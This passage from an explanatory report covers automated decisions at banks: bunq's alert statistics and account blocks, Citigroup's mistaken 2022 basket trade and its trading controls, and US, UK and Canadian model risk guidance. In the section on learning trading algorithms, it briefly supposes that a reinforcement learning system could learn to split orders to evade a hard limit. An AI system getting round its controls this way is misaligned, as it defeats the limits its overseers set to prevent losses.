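A court case in The Hague shows why it matters whether software or an employee takes each step. bunq's software flagged a payment by Brenno de Winter, a cybersecurity expert. bunq investigated him and blocked his accounts, then unblocked them after reviewing his documents. De Winter demanded information about the investigation and the logic behind his risk profile. Computable reports that the judge rejected the demand because criminals could use such information to evade the bank's controls. The judge also found that the software had produced the alert without human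 involvement, but that the alert had no consequences until an employee decided to investigate. De Winter has appealed.

The judge's distinction seems right if analysts dismiss most alerts. If analysts nearly always acted on alerts, De Winter could argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the alert itself was the decision. But human involvement did not guarantee good treatment. The court accepted that employees had carried out every step after the alert, and one of those steps was blocking De Winter's accounts too early.

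### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose the invented bank monitors 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 1,000 are really suspicious. Its software detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7% of the alerts are correct, even though the software clears 99% of legitimate payments, because there are 999 legitimate payments for every suspicious one. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*), where *s* is the share of payments that are suspicious, *d* is the share of suspicious payments the software detects, and *f* is the share of legitimate payments it flags.

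At 15 minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 2,700 hours a month. If an analyst can do 120 hours of careful review a month, the bank needs 22 or 23 analysts. They will find nothing wrong in 13 of every 14 alerts, and that repetition could easily lead them to start choosing the same reason from a list.

bunq was right that catching more suspicious payments usually means more false alarms. If the invented bank lowered its alert threshold so that the software detected 90% of suspicious transactions but flagged 2% of legitimate ones, it would catch 100 more suspicious payments a month. It would also have 20,880 alerts and need 5,220 hours to review them. With the same staff, each alert would get less than eight minutes, and the analysts might overlook more than the extra 100 cases.

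### Closing alerts unread

A bank can save time by letting software close the lowest-ranked alerts automatically. If the invented bank does this with 6,000 of its 10,790 alerts, it saves 1,500 hours a month, and fewer innocent customers have to answer questions about their payments. But if 30 of the 800 correct alerts are among those 6,000, the bank catches 770 suspicious transactions instead of 800, and its staff don't know about the 30 it missed.

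To estimate how many it misses, the bank can have analysts review a random sample of the closed alerts. Reviewing 600 of the 6,000 would take 150 hours, a tenth of the time saved, and would find about three suspicious transactions on average. Multiplying by ten gives the true number, 30, but the estimate is imprecise. With only three cases found, the true number could be anywhere from fewer than 10 to more than 80. Even finding none would not prove much, since this would happen about 4% of the time if the true number were 30. After a year of sampling, the bank would have found about 36 cases and could estimate the monthly number at roughly 20 to 40.

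The analysts should not know which alerts come from the sample, or they may assume that the software was right to close them. The bank also has to decide in advance what result would make it stop closing alerts automatically.

Sampling closed alerts doesn't reveal the 200 suspicious transactions that never caused an alert. Only about one in 4,900 unflagged transactions is suspicious, so reviewing 5,000 at random would take 1,250 hours and find about one. Examining whole accounts that look risky for other reasons is more efficient, and is how DNB found the young customer for whom bunq's software had generated no alerts.

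### Learning from the cases the system selected

Many banks want their software to learn from analysts' decisions, so that it stops flagging the kinds of payments analysts always dismiss. But analysts normally see only the payments the software has flagged. A lender similarly can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it does learn whether approved borrowers repay. A bank rarely learns whether a flagged customer was really laundering money, so it has to treat its analysts' opinions as the correct answers.

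Suppose 700 of the invented bank's 1,000 suspicious transactions follow an old pattern, such as large cash deposits. The other 300 pass through the accounts of money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts. The software flags 665 of the first kind but only 135 of the second, 800 in total. If the developers treat every unflagged transaction as legitimate, the next version will be trained on 135 mule transactions marked suspicious and 165 marked legitimate. It will probably give mule transactions lower scores, so analysts will see even fewer of them.

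The usual performance figures can improve while this happens. Suppose the new version flags 679 payments of the old kind and 90 mule payments, and false alerts fall from 9,990 to 8,000. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 7.4% to 8.8%, and analysts have fewer alerts to review. But the bank now misses 231 suspicious transactions a month, up from 200, and most of those 231 involve mules.

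Poor reviews can lead to further mistakes. If an analyst closes a suspicious incoming payment as a "regular business expense", a system that learns from her decision will treat similar payments as harmless. DNB did not accuse bunq of training its software on such decisions. But bunq approved the flower trader's payments more quickly once it had approved the counterparty, which can repeat an early mistake in much the same way. DNB objected that a bank can rely on an earlier investigation only if it can show that the investigation was sound.

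A bank can limit the damage by keeping "nobody reviewed this" separate from "an analyst found this legitimate" in its training data. It should also include the random samples and weight them by how many alerts they represent. If analysts review a random one in ten closed alerts, each result should count ten times, because it also represents nine alerts that nobody reviewed. A second analyst should check some of the labels, since random selection doesn't correct careless decisions. A self-learning system needs these checks before each update, because an update can hide the cases that would show it was a mistake.

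### Payments that take ten seconds

Analysts often have time to review money-laundering alerts before the bank acts, but they don't for fraud alerts on instant payments. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (2024/886), an instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds. Banks in the euro area have had to accept such transfers since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. Ten seconds is too short for a 15-minute review, so software has to let the payment through or stop it, and a person can only review the decision afterwards.

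The software should block a payment if the expected loss from letting it through is greater than the expected cost of blocking it wrongly. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from a fraud and *c* the cost to an honest customer of a wrong block, the software should block when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *L*). For a €2,000 transfer and a cost of €40, the threshold is about 2%. Blocking payments at that threshold would be worthwhile even though about 98 of every 100 blocks would be wrong.

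The calculation depends on how quickly someone reviews the block. If customers have to wait a whole weekend and the cost of a wrong block rises to €100, the threshold rises to 4.8%, so a bank with slow reviewers should block fewer payments. It may not do so, because the customer bears much of that cost, while the bank may have to refund a fraud.

A bank can also limit what the software blocks. A customer can still buy food and pay her rent if the software stops one transfer, but not if it blocks her whole account. If it blocks an account, the block could expire after a few hours unless an analyst confirms it. Analysts should review blocks on accounts that receive wages or benefits first, even if other alerts have higher fraud scores.

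### Accounts restricted without an explanation

In January 2025, Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ordered bunq to reopen a customer's account (Kifid, 2025). bunq had blocked the account in 2024 and, after he complained to Kifid, closed it with immediate effect. bunq said that his transactions differed from normal daily use and that they pointed to illegal activity, but it refused to give details. It later added that it had been unable to complete its checks on him.

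Kifid accepted that bunq probably had suspicions, and that bunq's terms allowed it to close an account on suspicion. Kifid still found the closure unacceptable, because bunq had not substantiated its suspicions and the customer denied doing anything wrong. There was also no sign that bunq had asked him questions before deciding that it couldn't complete its checks. According to the customer, Kifid had already made bunq reverse an earlier attempt to block and close his account.

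bunq doesn't always lose such cases. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0212* (2026) allowed it to close another customer's account and rejected his claims. Individual rulings can't show how often banks restrict accounts wrongly, since most customers probably never take a complaint that far. The January decision also doesn't say whether software or an employee imposed the block.

Both DNB and Kifid, however, faulted bunq for acting without adequate reasons, DNB when it let payments through and Kifid when it closed an account. A proper record of what the analyst saw, asked and concluded would have helped bunq in both disputes. DNB's fine works out at €650,000 for each of the four files, while Kifid ordered bunq only to restore the account and rejected the customer's claim for €384 in damages. A bank that considered only these penalties would close accounts too readily.

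### Human intervention from July 2027

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to make automated decisions, including with AI, on certain conditions (Article 76). The systems may use only data the bank obtained through its customer checks under the regulation. Customers can ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU).

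Article 76 also requires meaningful human intervention in three kinds of decision:

- whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer;
- whether to carry out an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the bank;
- whether to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

Under these rules, software could not close an account by itself. The last item, increasing the checks, could affect more customers. If software found that someone no longer fitted bunq's regular user profile and automatically started a more intensive investigation, that would probably count, so a person would have to be involved. An analyst who only confirms the software's choice with a stock phrase would hardly provide meaningful intervention, particularly if the phrase contradicts the transaction.

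The list does not include blocking a payment from an existing customer's account. Banks can therefore probably go on stopping instant payments automatically, which they need to do to prevent fraud. But a temporary block on a whole account can harm a customer as much as closing it, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to distinguish from a decision to end the relationship. Article 22 GDPR may still protect the customer if the effects are serious enough. The AI Act protects customers less, because it exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. To be safe, a bank should have an analyst review every account block promptly, whether or not the customer complains.

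## Citigroup's mistaken trade of 2022: limits, warnings and stop controls

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's London broker, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and it couldn't take back those sales the way a bank can lift a mistaken block on a customer's account. The error was the trader's, and the trading algorithm performed as Citigroup expected, so the case is a test of the controls around automated trading rather than the quality of a model.

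The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning of the trade almost minute by minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. The deal exposed Citigroup to a fall in the market, and the trader wanted to hedge part of that exposure by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet add-in for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order system. The screen had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The resulting basket contained 349 stocks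 in 13 countries.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price of the index and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. If the system had left the field blank, it would not have appeared to confirm the total.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
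|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn | $196bn |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn | $189bn |
| Trading system suspends orders while selling | 242 | $163bn | $24.6bn |
| Trader cancels the basket | 42 | $24.6bn | None |

Only 0.3% of the basket traded, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The algorithm used a volume-weighted average price strategy, which divides each order into small pieces and spreads them over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. This slow schedule probably limited the damage as much as some of the controls did. No control had suspended the last $24.6 billion, and a strategy that sold immediately would have sent far more of it to the market.

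### The hard blocks

A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override. The London desk had two relevant hard blocks, which limited each single-stock order to $2 billion and 200 million shares. The mistaken basket contained 349 stocks, and the average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so the $2 billion limit would not have stopped any of the basket if its value had been spread evenly.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block. A block there would have cancelled the whole basket, and Citigroup would have sold nothing. Citigroup added the limit in London on 13 May, eleven days after the incident. It had already cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million, but 349 orders of that size would still add up to $87 billion, so a limit on the whole basket was still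 needed.

The $4 billion limit is high. If a trader meant to enter $58 million but typed $3.9 billion, the order would still go through, and it would be nearly three times what Citigroup sold by mistake. A lower limit would catch more errors but also block real business, since the client's deal that morning alone created an exposure of more than $1 billion. A bank can reduce this conflict by requiring a second person to approve baskets between, say, $100 million and $4 billion.

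London also lacked a hard block based on the number of shares that normally trade in a day. Citigroup applied such a limit, at 95% of daily volume, to orders that traders sent straight to the market, but not to orders that passed through its algorithms. According to the FCA, the same limit would have cancelled every order in the basket.

Traders must also be unable to change a hard block themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-value setting in another system 985 times without the approval the bank's policy required.

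### 711 warnings in one window

The order system showed the hard blocks in the same window as the soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader may override. The window contained 711 lines, showing 18 at a time. Reading them all at two seconds a line would have taken 24 minutes. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and chose to override.

The most useful warning came from a soft block with a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price feed, it stated only that the system could not find the basket's total value. A single line at the top with that value and the limit would have been far more informative than the other 710 warnings.

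The hundreds of warnings also showed that something was badly wrong with the whole basket. The system's warning threshold for a single order was $50 million, while the average order in a correct $58 million basket would have been worth about $166,000. But the system presented the warnings as separate problems and let the trader dismiss them with one click.

A better warning window might still have failed. After overriding the warnings, the trader clicked "OK" on a short confirmation showing the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. By then the trader had checked the value in the faulty field and presumably believed it. Unlike a warning, a hard limit does not rely on the person who made a mistake to recognise it.

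The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, recommends in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. It also recommends alerting monitoring staff when an order triggers several soft blocks. The alert would probably have helped more in this case, because a trader who re-enters an order can repeat the mistake, whereas a colleague would have seen the $196 billion without first seeing the reassuring figure of 58 million.

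### Alerts that nobody escalated

Within about six seconds of receiving the orders, Citigroup's trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts did not stop the orders; they went to a monitoring tool. The team that usually monitored it was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the mistaken order. The team had also had a vacancy for a year.

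The covering desk normally looked after orders from outside clients. When European shares began to fall, its staff phoned other trading desks, checked the newswires and answered clients' questions about it. They did not connect the fall with the alerts in their own monitoring tool, which showed that the orders all came from one trader.

A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts from the trading system, so the team did not see most of the value involved. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had answered.

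One desk thus had hundreds of alerts and the other team had eight, but none of the alerts covered the whole event. Email was also too slow. Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million a minute, so cancelling the basket one minute after the first alerts would have limited sales to roughly $100 million instead of $1.4 billion. To act that quickly, the monitoring staff need authority to stop orders themselves if the trader doesn't answer the phone.

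The automatic suspensions worked better, but one of them had too high a threshold. It stopped trading in a stock whose price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. A European index that excludes British shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%. A temporary threshold should have an expiry date, so that it returns to its old value unless someone renews it.

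### Cancelling the order

At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's deal correctly. The trader expected to see a positive exposure of just over $1 billion, but the system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. At its average rate of selling, Citigroup would have sold another $350 million in those three and a half minutes.

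The trader discovered the error while checking something else. The suspended orders posed a further danger because the monitoring desk was authorized to release them. If an employee had mistaken the suspensions for a technical fault, up to $163 billion of sell orders could have become active again.

Citigroup lost $48 million. Banking Dive reports that the bank described the matter as an individual error that it identified and corrected within minutes. That is accurate, and most of the basket never reached the market. But the PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, and the basket limit missing for this trade had been in place in New York for nine years.

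The PRA fined Citigroup £33.88 million and the FCA fined it £27.77 million, a total of about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The FCA based its fine on the revenue earned since May 2013 by the desks that used the order system. New York introduced its basket limit that month, so Citigroup paid a larger fine for having known about the right control for so long without copying it.

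BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, fined a separate Citigroup company €12.975 million for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* links the fine to the same incident. The German company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, according to Banking Dive, but remained responsible for it.

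### The European rules

The EU's detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. They apply when an algorithm determines any parameter of an order, such as timing, price or quantity. ESMA says a firm cannot avoid them by having a trader approve each order, because the algorithm has still determined the parameter. Under Article 22 GDPR, by contrast, a person's real involvement affects whether the article applies.

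| Duty | What the firm must do | What happened at Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test algorithms before use and after each material change, and test whether systems can handle twice their recent peak volume | It tested each system separately and not an order's path through all of them |
| Controlled deployment | Obtain approval from a person chosen by senior management, and set limits on instruments, orders, positions and venues before launch | The incident did not involve a new algorithm |
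| Pre-trade limits | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value, volume, messages or repeated execution | No hard limit covered the basket's total value |
| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader and an independent risk function watch, with alerts within five seconds of an event | Alerts appeared within seconds, but nobody escalated them |
| Annual self-assessment | Review algorithms, governance and continuity plans, and have senior management approve the report | The 15% price threshold went two years without a review |
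| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | The trader needed several attempts to cancel one basket |

ESMA's briefing explains how it interprets these duties, but it does not bind firms. For example, ESMA expects limits on the whole order as well as on the small pieces an algorithm splits it into. The total can be far too large even when each piece is harmless, as Citigroup's basket showed. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of the pieces, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending more.

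Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU, and firms there must also follow the FCA's rulebook, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* explains. The PRA has its own algorithmic trading rules for the firms it supervises. The main duties still appear to be the same in Britain and the EU, and the practical difference is who interprets them. ESMA's briefing is addressed to EU supervisors and firms, while British firms look to the FCA and the PRA.

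The gap may widen. The FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), a consultation open until 16 October, proposes changing some neighbouring rules. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the FCA would move the rules on trading venues' systems into its own rulebook and revoke those on market-making agreements. The law firm does not list RTS 6 among the rules affected.

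### Stopping the wrong component

A kill function is simple to use if staff know what to stop. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American broker, did not know what to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. A new type of order reactivated old code on the eighth server, which then sent a stream of unwanted orders to the market.

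Knight's staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse because the fault was in the old code, which those servers then began to run too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

RTS 6 addresses this danger by requiring firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A firm that can't do this within a minute or two should stop everything the faulty component might be controlling, even if that includes working systems.

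### What a stop costs

Stopping an algorithm cancels future trades but leaves the bank with the positions it has already taken. When Citigroup's trader cancelled the basket, the bank still had a short position worth far more than it had intended to sell. It could buy the shares back quickly and risk pushing up their prices, or buy them back slowly and risk the market rising in the meantime.

A stop can also leave a bank without a hedge. If Citigroup's systems had shut down before any hedging, the client's deal would have left the bank with an exposure of about $1.1 billion, and a 1% fall in the market would have cost it nearly $11 million. When a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, stops trading, investors also have fewer firms to trade with. If several market makers stop during the same fall, prices may drop further. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to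 shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading.

Stopping only one of two linked orders can do more harm than stopping neither. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to transfer its shares from another bank, so Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares of one company at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, divided it in two and bought 2 million shares just before the close. They found the rejected sale too late. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring tool did not show that the two orders were linked.

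A short pause, however, often costs little. Citigroup's mistaken sales cost an average of about $3.5 million a minute, so a two-minute pause could have saved about $7 million. If the order had been a correct $58 million hedge and the market had moved 0.05% against the bank during the pause, the delay would have cost $29,000. On these figures, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above roughly 0.4%. The same comparison applies to blocking an instant payment, except that in trading the bank bears nearly all the cost of an unnecessary pause.

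Because costs differ so much, a bank should have several levels of intervention below the kill function. A hedging desk could use levels like these:

| Trigger | Response | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A basket exceeds $100 million | A second person confirms the total | All other orders |
| A basket exceeds $4 billion | The order system rejects it | All other orders |
| A stock moves 5% after the order arrives | The system suspends trading in that stock | Trading in other stocks |
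| The desk's position is $200 million away from its target | The system accepts only orders that bring it closer | Hedging |
| Staff can't find the faulty component within two minutes | The kill function cancels everything | Manual hedging through a separate route |

Citigroup would have reached the $200 million trigger in under three minutes at its average rate of selling, even if every earlier control had failed.

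The separate route also needs testing. Citigroup's trader made the mistake while entering the basket by hand because one tool was unavailable, on a morning when a price feed was also missing. Staff who rarely use a fallback, and have less information when they do, are more likely to make errors. The bank should rehearse using the fallback under those conditions and keep the hard limits in force. During rehearsals, it should also measure the time from the decision to stop until the last order is cancelled.

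### When a trading algorithm learns

In Citigroup's case a person supplied the wrong number, but a model could also produce one. ESMA notes that some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. It expects firms to consider the full range of signals such a model might produce when they set their limits. A hard limit on the whole basket would stop an order for $444 billion whether it came from a trader or a model.

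ESMA requires firms to retest an algorithm after a "material change", which it defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. It says firms should consider retesting after, for example, retraining or modifying a machine learning component. Retraining is not necessarily material, but it usually can alter behaviour, so a firm that skips the tests would need evidence that nothing important has changed. Firms must also approve and record each material change, including when it was made.

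Small changes can add up. Suppose a firm retrains its model every night and retests it only if the average order size has changed by more than 5% since the previous night. If the size grows by 1% each night, no update triggers a test, yet after 60 nights the orders are 82% larger. The firm can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it tested, which would trigger a test on the fifth night. ESMA warns of this kind of accumulation, and supervisors of bank models have similar worries about self-updating systems in general.

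British supervisors have been less specific about learning systems. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, and it set no separate expectations for machine learning. Most of the firms had a clear definition of a material change, and some looked for changes staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others had not documented one. Some firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms did not properly understand how the suppliers had developed them.

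The FCA praised firms that tested algorithms on data from periods of market stress and then made small, closely watched trades in the real market. A learning system needs both steps, because historical prices can't show how other traders would have reacted to its orders. A reinforcement learning system trained on those prices may learn that it can sell large amounts without moving the price.

Such a system could also learn to get around a limit. ESMA says traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A system rewarded for each completed sale might find the same method by trial and error, although nobody intended it. A limit on the total it may sell in an hour would prevent this. Checks on AI agents before they act use a similar idea.

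EU law leaves much of this to firms. RTS 6 does not mention AI, and the AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so ESMA relies on existing duties. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, which ESMA takes to mean that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that firms should also cover AI in their annual self-assessments.

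ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the effect of their orders during the day and update their pre-trade limits accordingly. That would have helped with Citigroup's outdated 15% threshold. But if a limit widens automatically when prices become more volatile, a mistaken order that moves prices can loosen the control meant to stop it. A bank that lets its limits adapt should therefore also set a fixed outer limit that only its risk function can change.

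## Model risk guidance in the United States, Britain and Canada: coverage and self-updating models

A bank whose lending model retrains itself, like a firm with a learning trading algorithm, must decide when a series of small updates has produced a model that nobody has tested. Supervisors treat this decision as part of model risk management, the work of finding, testing and controlling the models a bank relies on. The United States, Britain and Canada each have one main text on the subject.

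The Canadian guidance covers the most systems, and the British guidance has the clearest passage on models that update themselves. The American guidance, which the agencies rewrote in April 2026, leaves out AI agents and has no specific rule on self-updating models. None of the three sets a numerical limit on how much a model may change, so banks have to design that control themselves.

### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

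In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the model risk guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The agencies later issued related documents, including a handbook for examiners and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that the guidance did not require small local banks to validate their models every year. Some banks or examiners had presumably thought it did.

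On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced these documents with a single twelve-page text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no such theory behind their design or use.

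The logistic regression that estimates default risk at the invented bank is clearly a model, unlike the bank's rule against lending to minors. The 9% cut-off is harder to classify. It is a fixed rule, but the bank chose it using a profit calculation, so it arguably rests on an economic theory. Citigroup's hard blocks would probably fall outside the definition, although the lack of one contributed to a loss of $48 million.

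The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does unusual business. If the invented bank's loans average £10,000, its 6,000 automatic approvals a month total £720 million a year, so it is probably far below the threshold. It still has a good reason to follow the guidance, because software alone decides 85% of its applications.

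Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for not following the guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes this limit explicit with the word "alone", and a footnote in SR 26-2 explains that the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law. An examiner should therefore not criticise a bank merely for lacking a list of its models, but could act if the bank made dangerous loans because nobody knew which model was setting the prices.

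This lets banks drop paperwork on harmless models, but it also weakens their validators. A validator who wants to delay a profitable launch can no longer argue that supervisors will enforce the guidance, so she has to persuade managers that the launch itself is unsafe.

### Materiality, early use and poor performance

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure, meaning how much business its output affects, and on its purpose. A model that manages financial risk or helps meet a regulatory requirement is usually more material than one that does neither. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for signs that it is becoming material. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, because several may rely on the same data. In the invented bank's case, the supplier's change to its income field would have made every model that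 used the field wrong at once.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. This definition gives little weight to harm that falls only on customers, as did the ratings that British firms gave their AI uses in 2024.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model before validation is finished. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people affected by them and consider controls such as limits on use. For example, if a new scam appears and developers build a detection model within a week, the bank could let the model refer payments to analysts, but not block them, until validators finish.

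A self-learning system would make this exception routine. If a model updates itself every night, the bank starts each day with a version that no validator has reviewed. SR 26-2 leaves open whether using each new version counts as a first use. A cautious bank would assume that it does and keep limits on the model permanently.

When a model performs much worse than expected, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. It can also apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output, such as adding a percentage point to the default risk in a town where the main employer has closed. People normally choose among these responses after reviewing the model's results. Dynamic recalibration adjusts the model before anyone has reviewed them, which can hide the need for the other responses.

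For example, suppose that 2% of the borrowers a model rates as the safer half used to default, and 8% of the other half. A year later the rates are 4% and 6%. The average is still 5%, so software that adjusts only the model's average predicted default rate makes no change, and a report comparing total predicted and actual defaults shows no error. But the model has become much worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The bank would notice this only by comparing predictions with outcomes in each half.

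SR 26-2 doesn't directly address self-updating models. Its most relevant passage makes the timing and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. This is a sensible reason to validate a learning model more often, but the passage doesn't specify how often.

### Agents outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other kinds of AI, including gradient boosting models that banks use for credit decisions.

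An opinion piece in American Banker objects that bankers now have to sort out many of the risks of agents for themselves. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. This is weak evidence about banks, since it isn't limited to them and few people used generative AI in 2021. But the objection doesn't depend on the figure, because banks are already deploying agents.

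In the footnote that contains the exclusion, the agencies state that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool that SR 26-2 does not cover. Agents therefore still need appropriate controls, and a bank that used one unsafely could still face supervisory action.

The exclusion is reasonable because much of the guidance concerns estimates that a bank can later compare with outcomes. An agent that reads a customer's message, looks up her loan and changes her repayment date doesn't produce one overall estimate that the bank could check this way. The bank could validate every prediction the agent uses and still miss the risk that the agent changes the wrong customer's loan.

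But the exclusion leaves the systems with the most freedom to act with the least specific guidance. It also means that SR 26-2 covers only part of some processes. If an agent gets an estimate from the bank's credit model and then sends the customer an offer, SR 26-2 applies to the model but not to the agent. Singapore's guidelines address agents directly.

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. Such a request only gathers opinions and evidence, so new guidance would probably still take some time.

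### Britain and models that adapt

The PRA set out its expectations in the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. The principles apply to UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if the PRA lets them use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the funds they must have available to absorb losses. Other firms may follow them voluntarily. The invented bank is probably too small to have its own capital models, so SS1/23 would not apply to its credit decisions, even if it automated all of them.

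SS1/23 has a broader scope than the American text for the firms it covers. Even a simple method whose output is not a number can be a model, so software that turns an applicant's bank statements into a written risk assessment could qualify. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI or agents, and the Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) web page confirms that the principles apply regardless of technology.

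Fixed rules are not models in Britain either, but the PRA expects firms to have sound and clearly documented controls on them. If the rules are complex and have a material effect on business decisions, the firm should also consider applying the relevant parts of its model controls. A set of 200 interacting knockout rules would count as complex, unlike a single cut-off.

SS1/23 defines dynamic models as those that can adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs. The definition includes models whose software automatically recalculates their hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, such as the step size η in the first section.

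Firms should retest a dynamic model after a material change, including a change that builds up over time. The test, which the PRA calls parallel outcomes analysis, compares the model's output before and after the change with what happened. According to KPMG (2023), firms should assess the total change from dynamic recalibration over a long enough period to tell whether they need to intervene.

The PRA originally proposed a separate clause on dynamic recalibration. The Bank of England's consultation response, *PS6/23*, explains that the PRA combined this clause with the one on model changes. A firm therefore can't argue that its model is unchanged merely because no developer altered it.

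The PRA lets firms decide how large a change must be to count as material and how long a period is sufficient. Their policies must include criteria for material changes, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole framework. Firms must assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and plan how to fix any shortcomings. These requirements make SS1/23 harder to ignore than SR 26-2, although both set expectations rather than detailed rules.

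### The PRA on AI since 2023

The PRA has so far applied SS1/23 to AI without adding separate rules. It discussed this with chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), which contains the agenda, allotted 80 of the 120 minutes to firms' difficulties and the guidance they needed, so the PRA was at least willing to hear suggestions.

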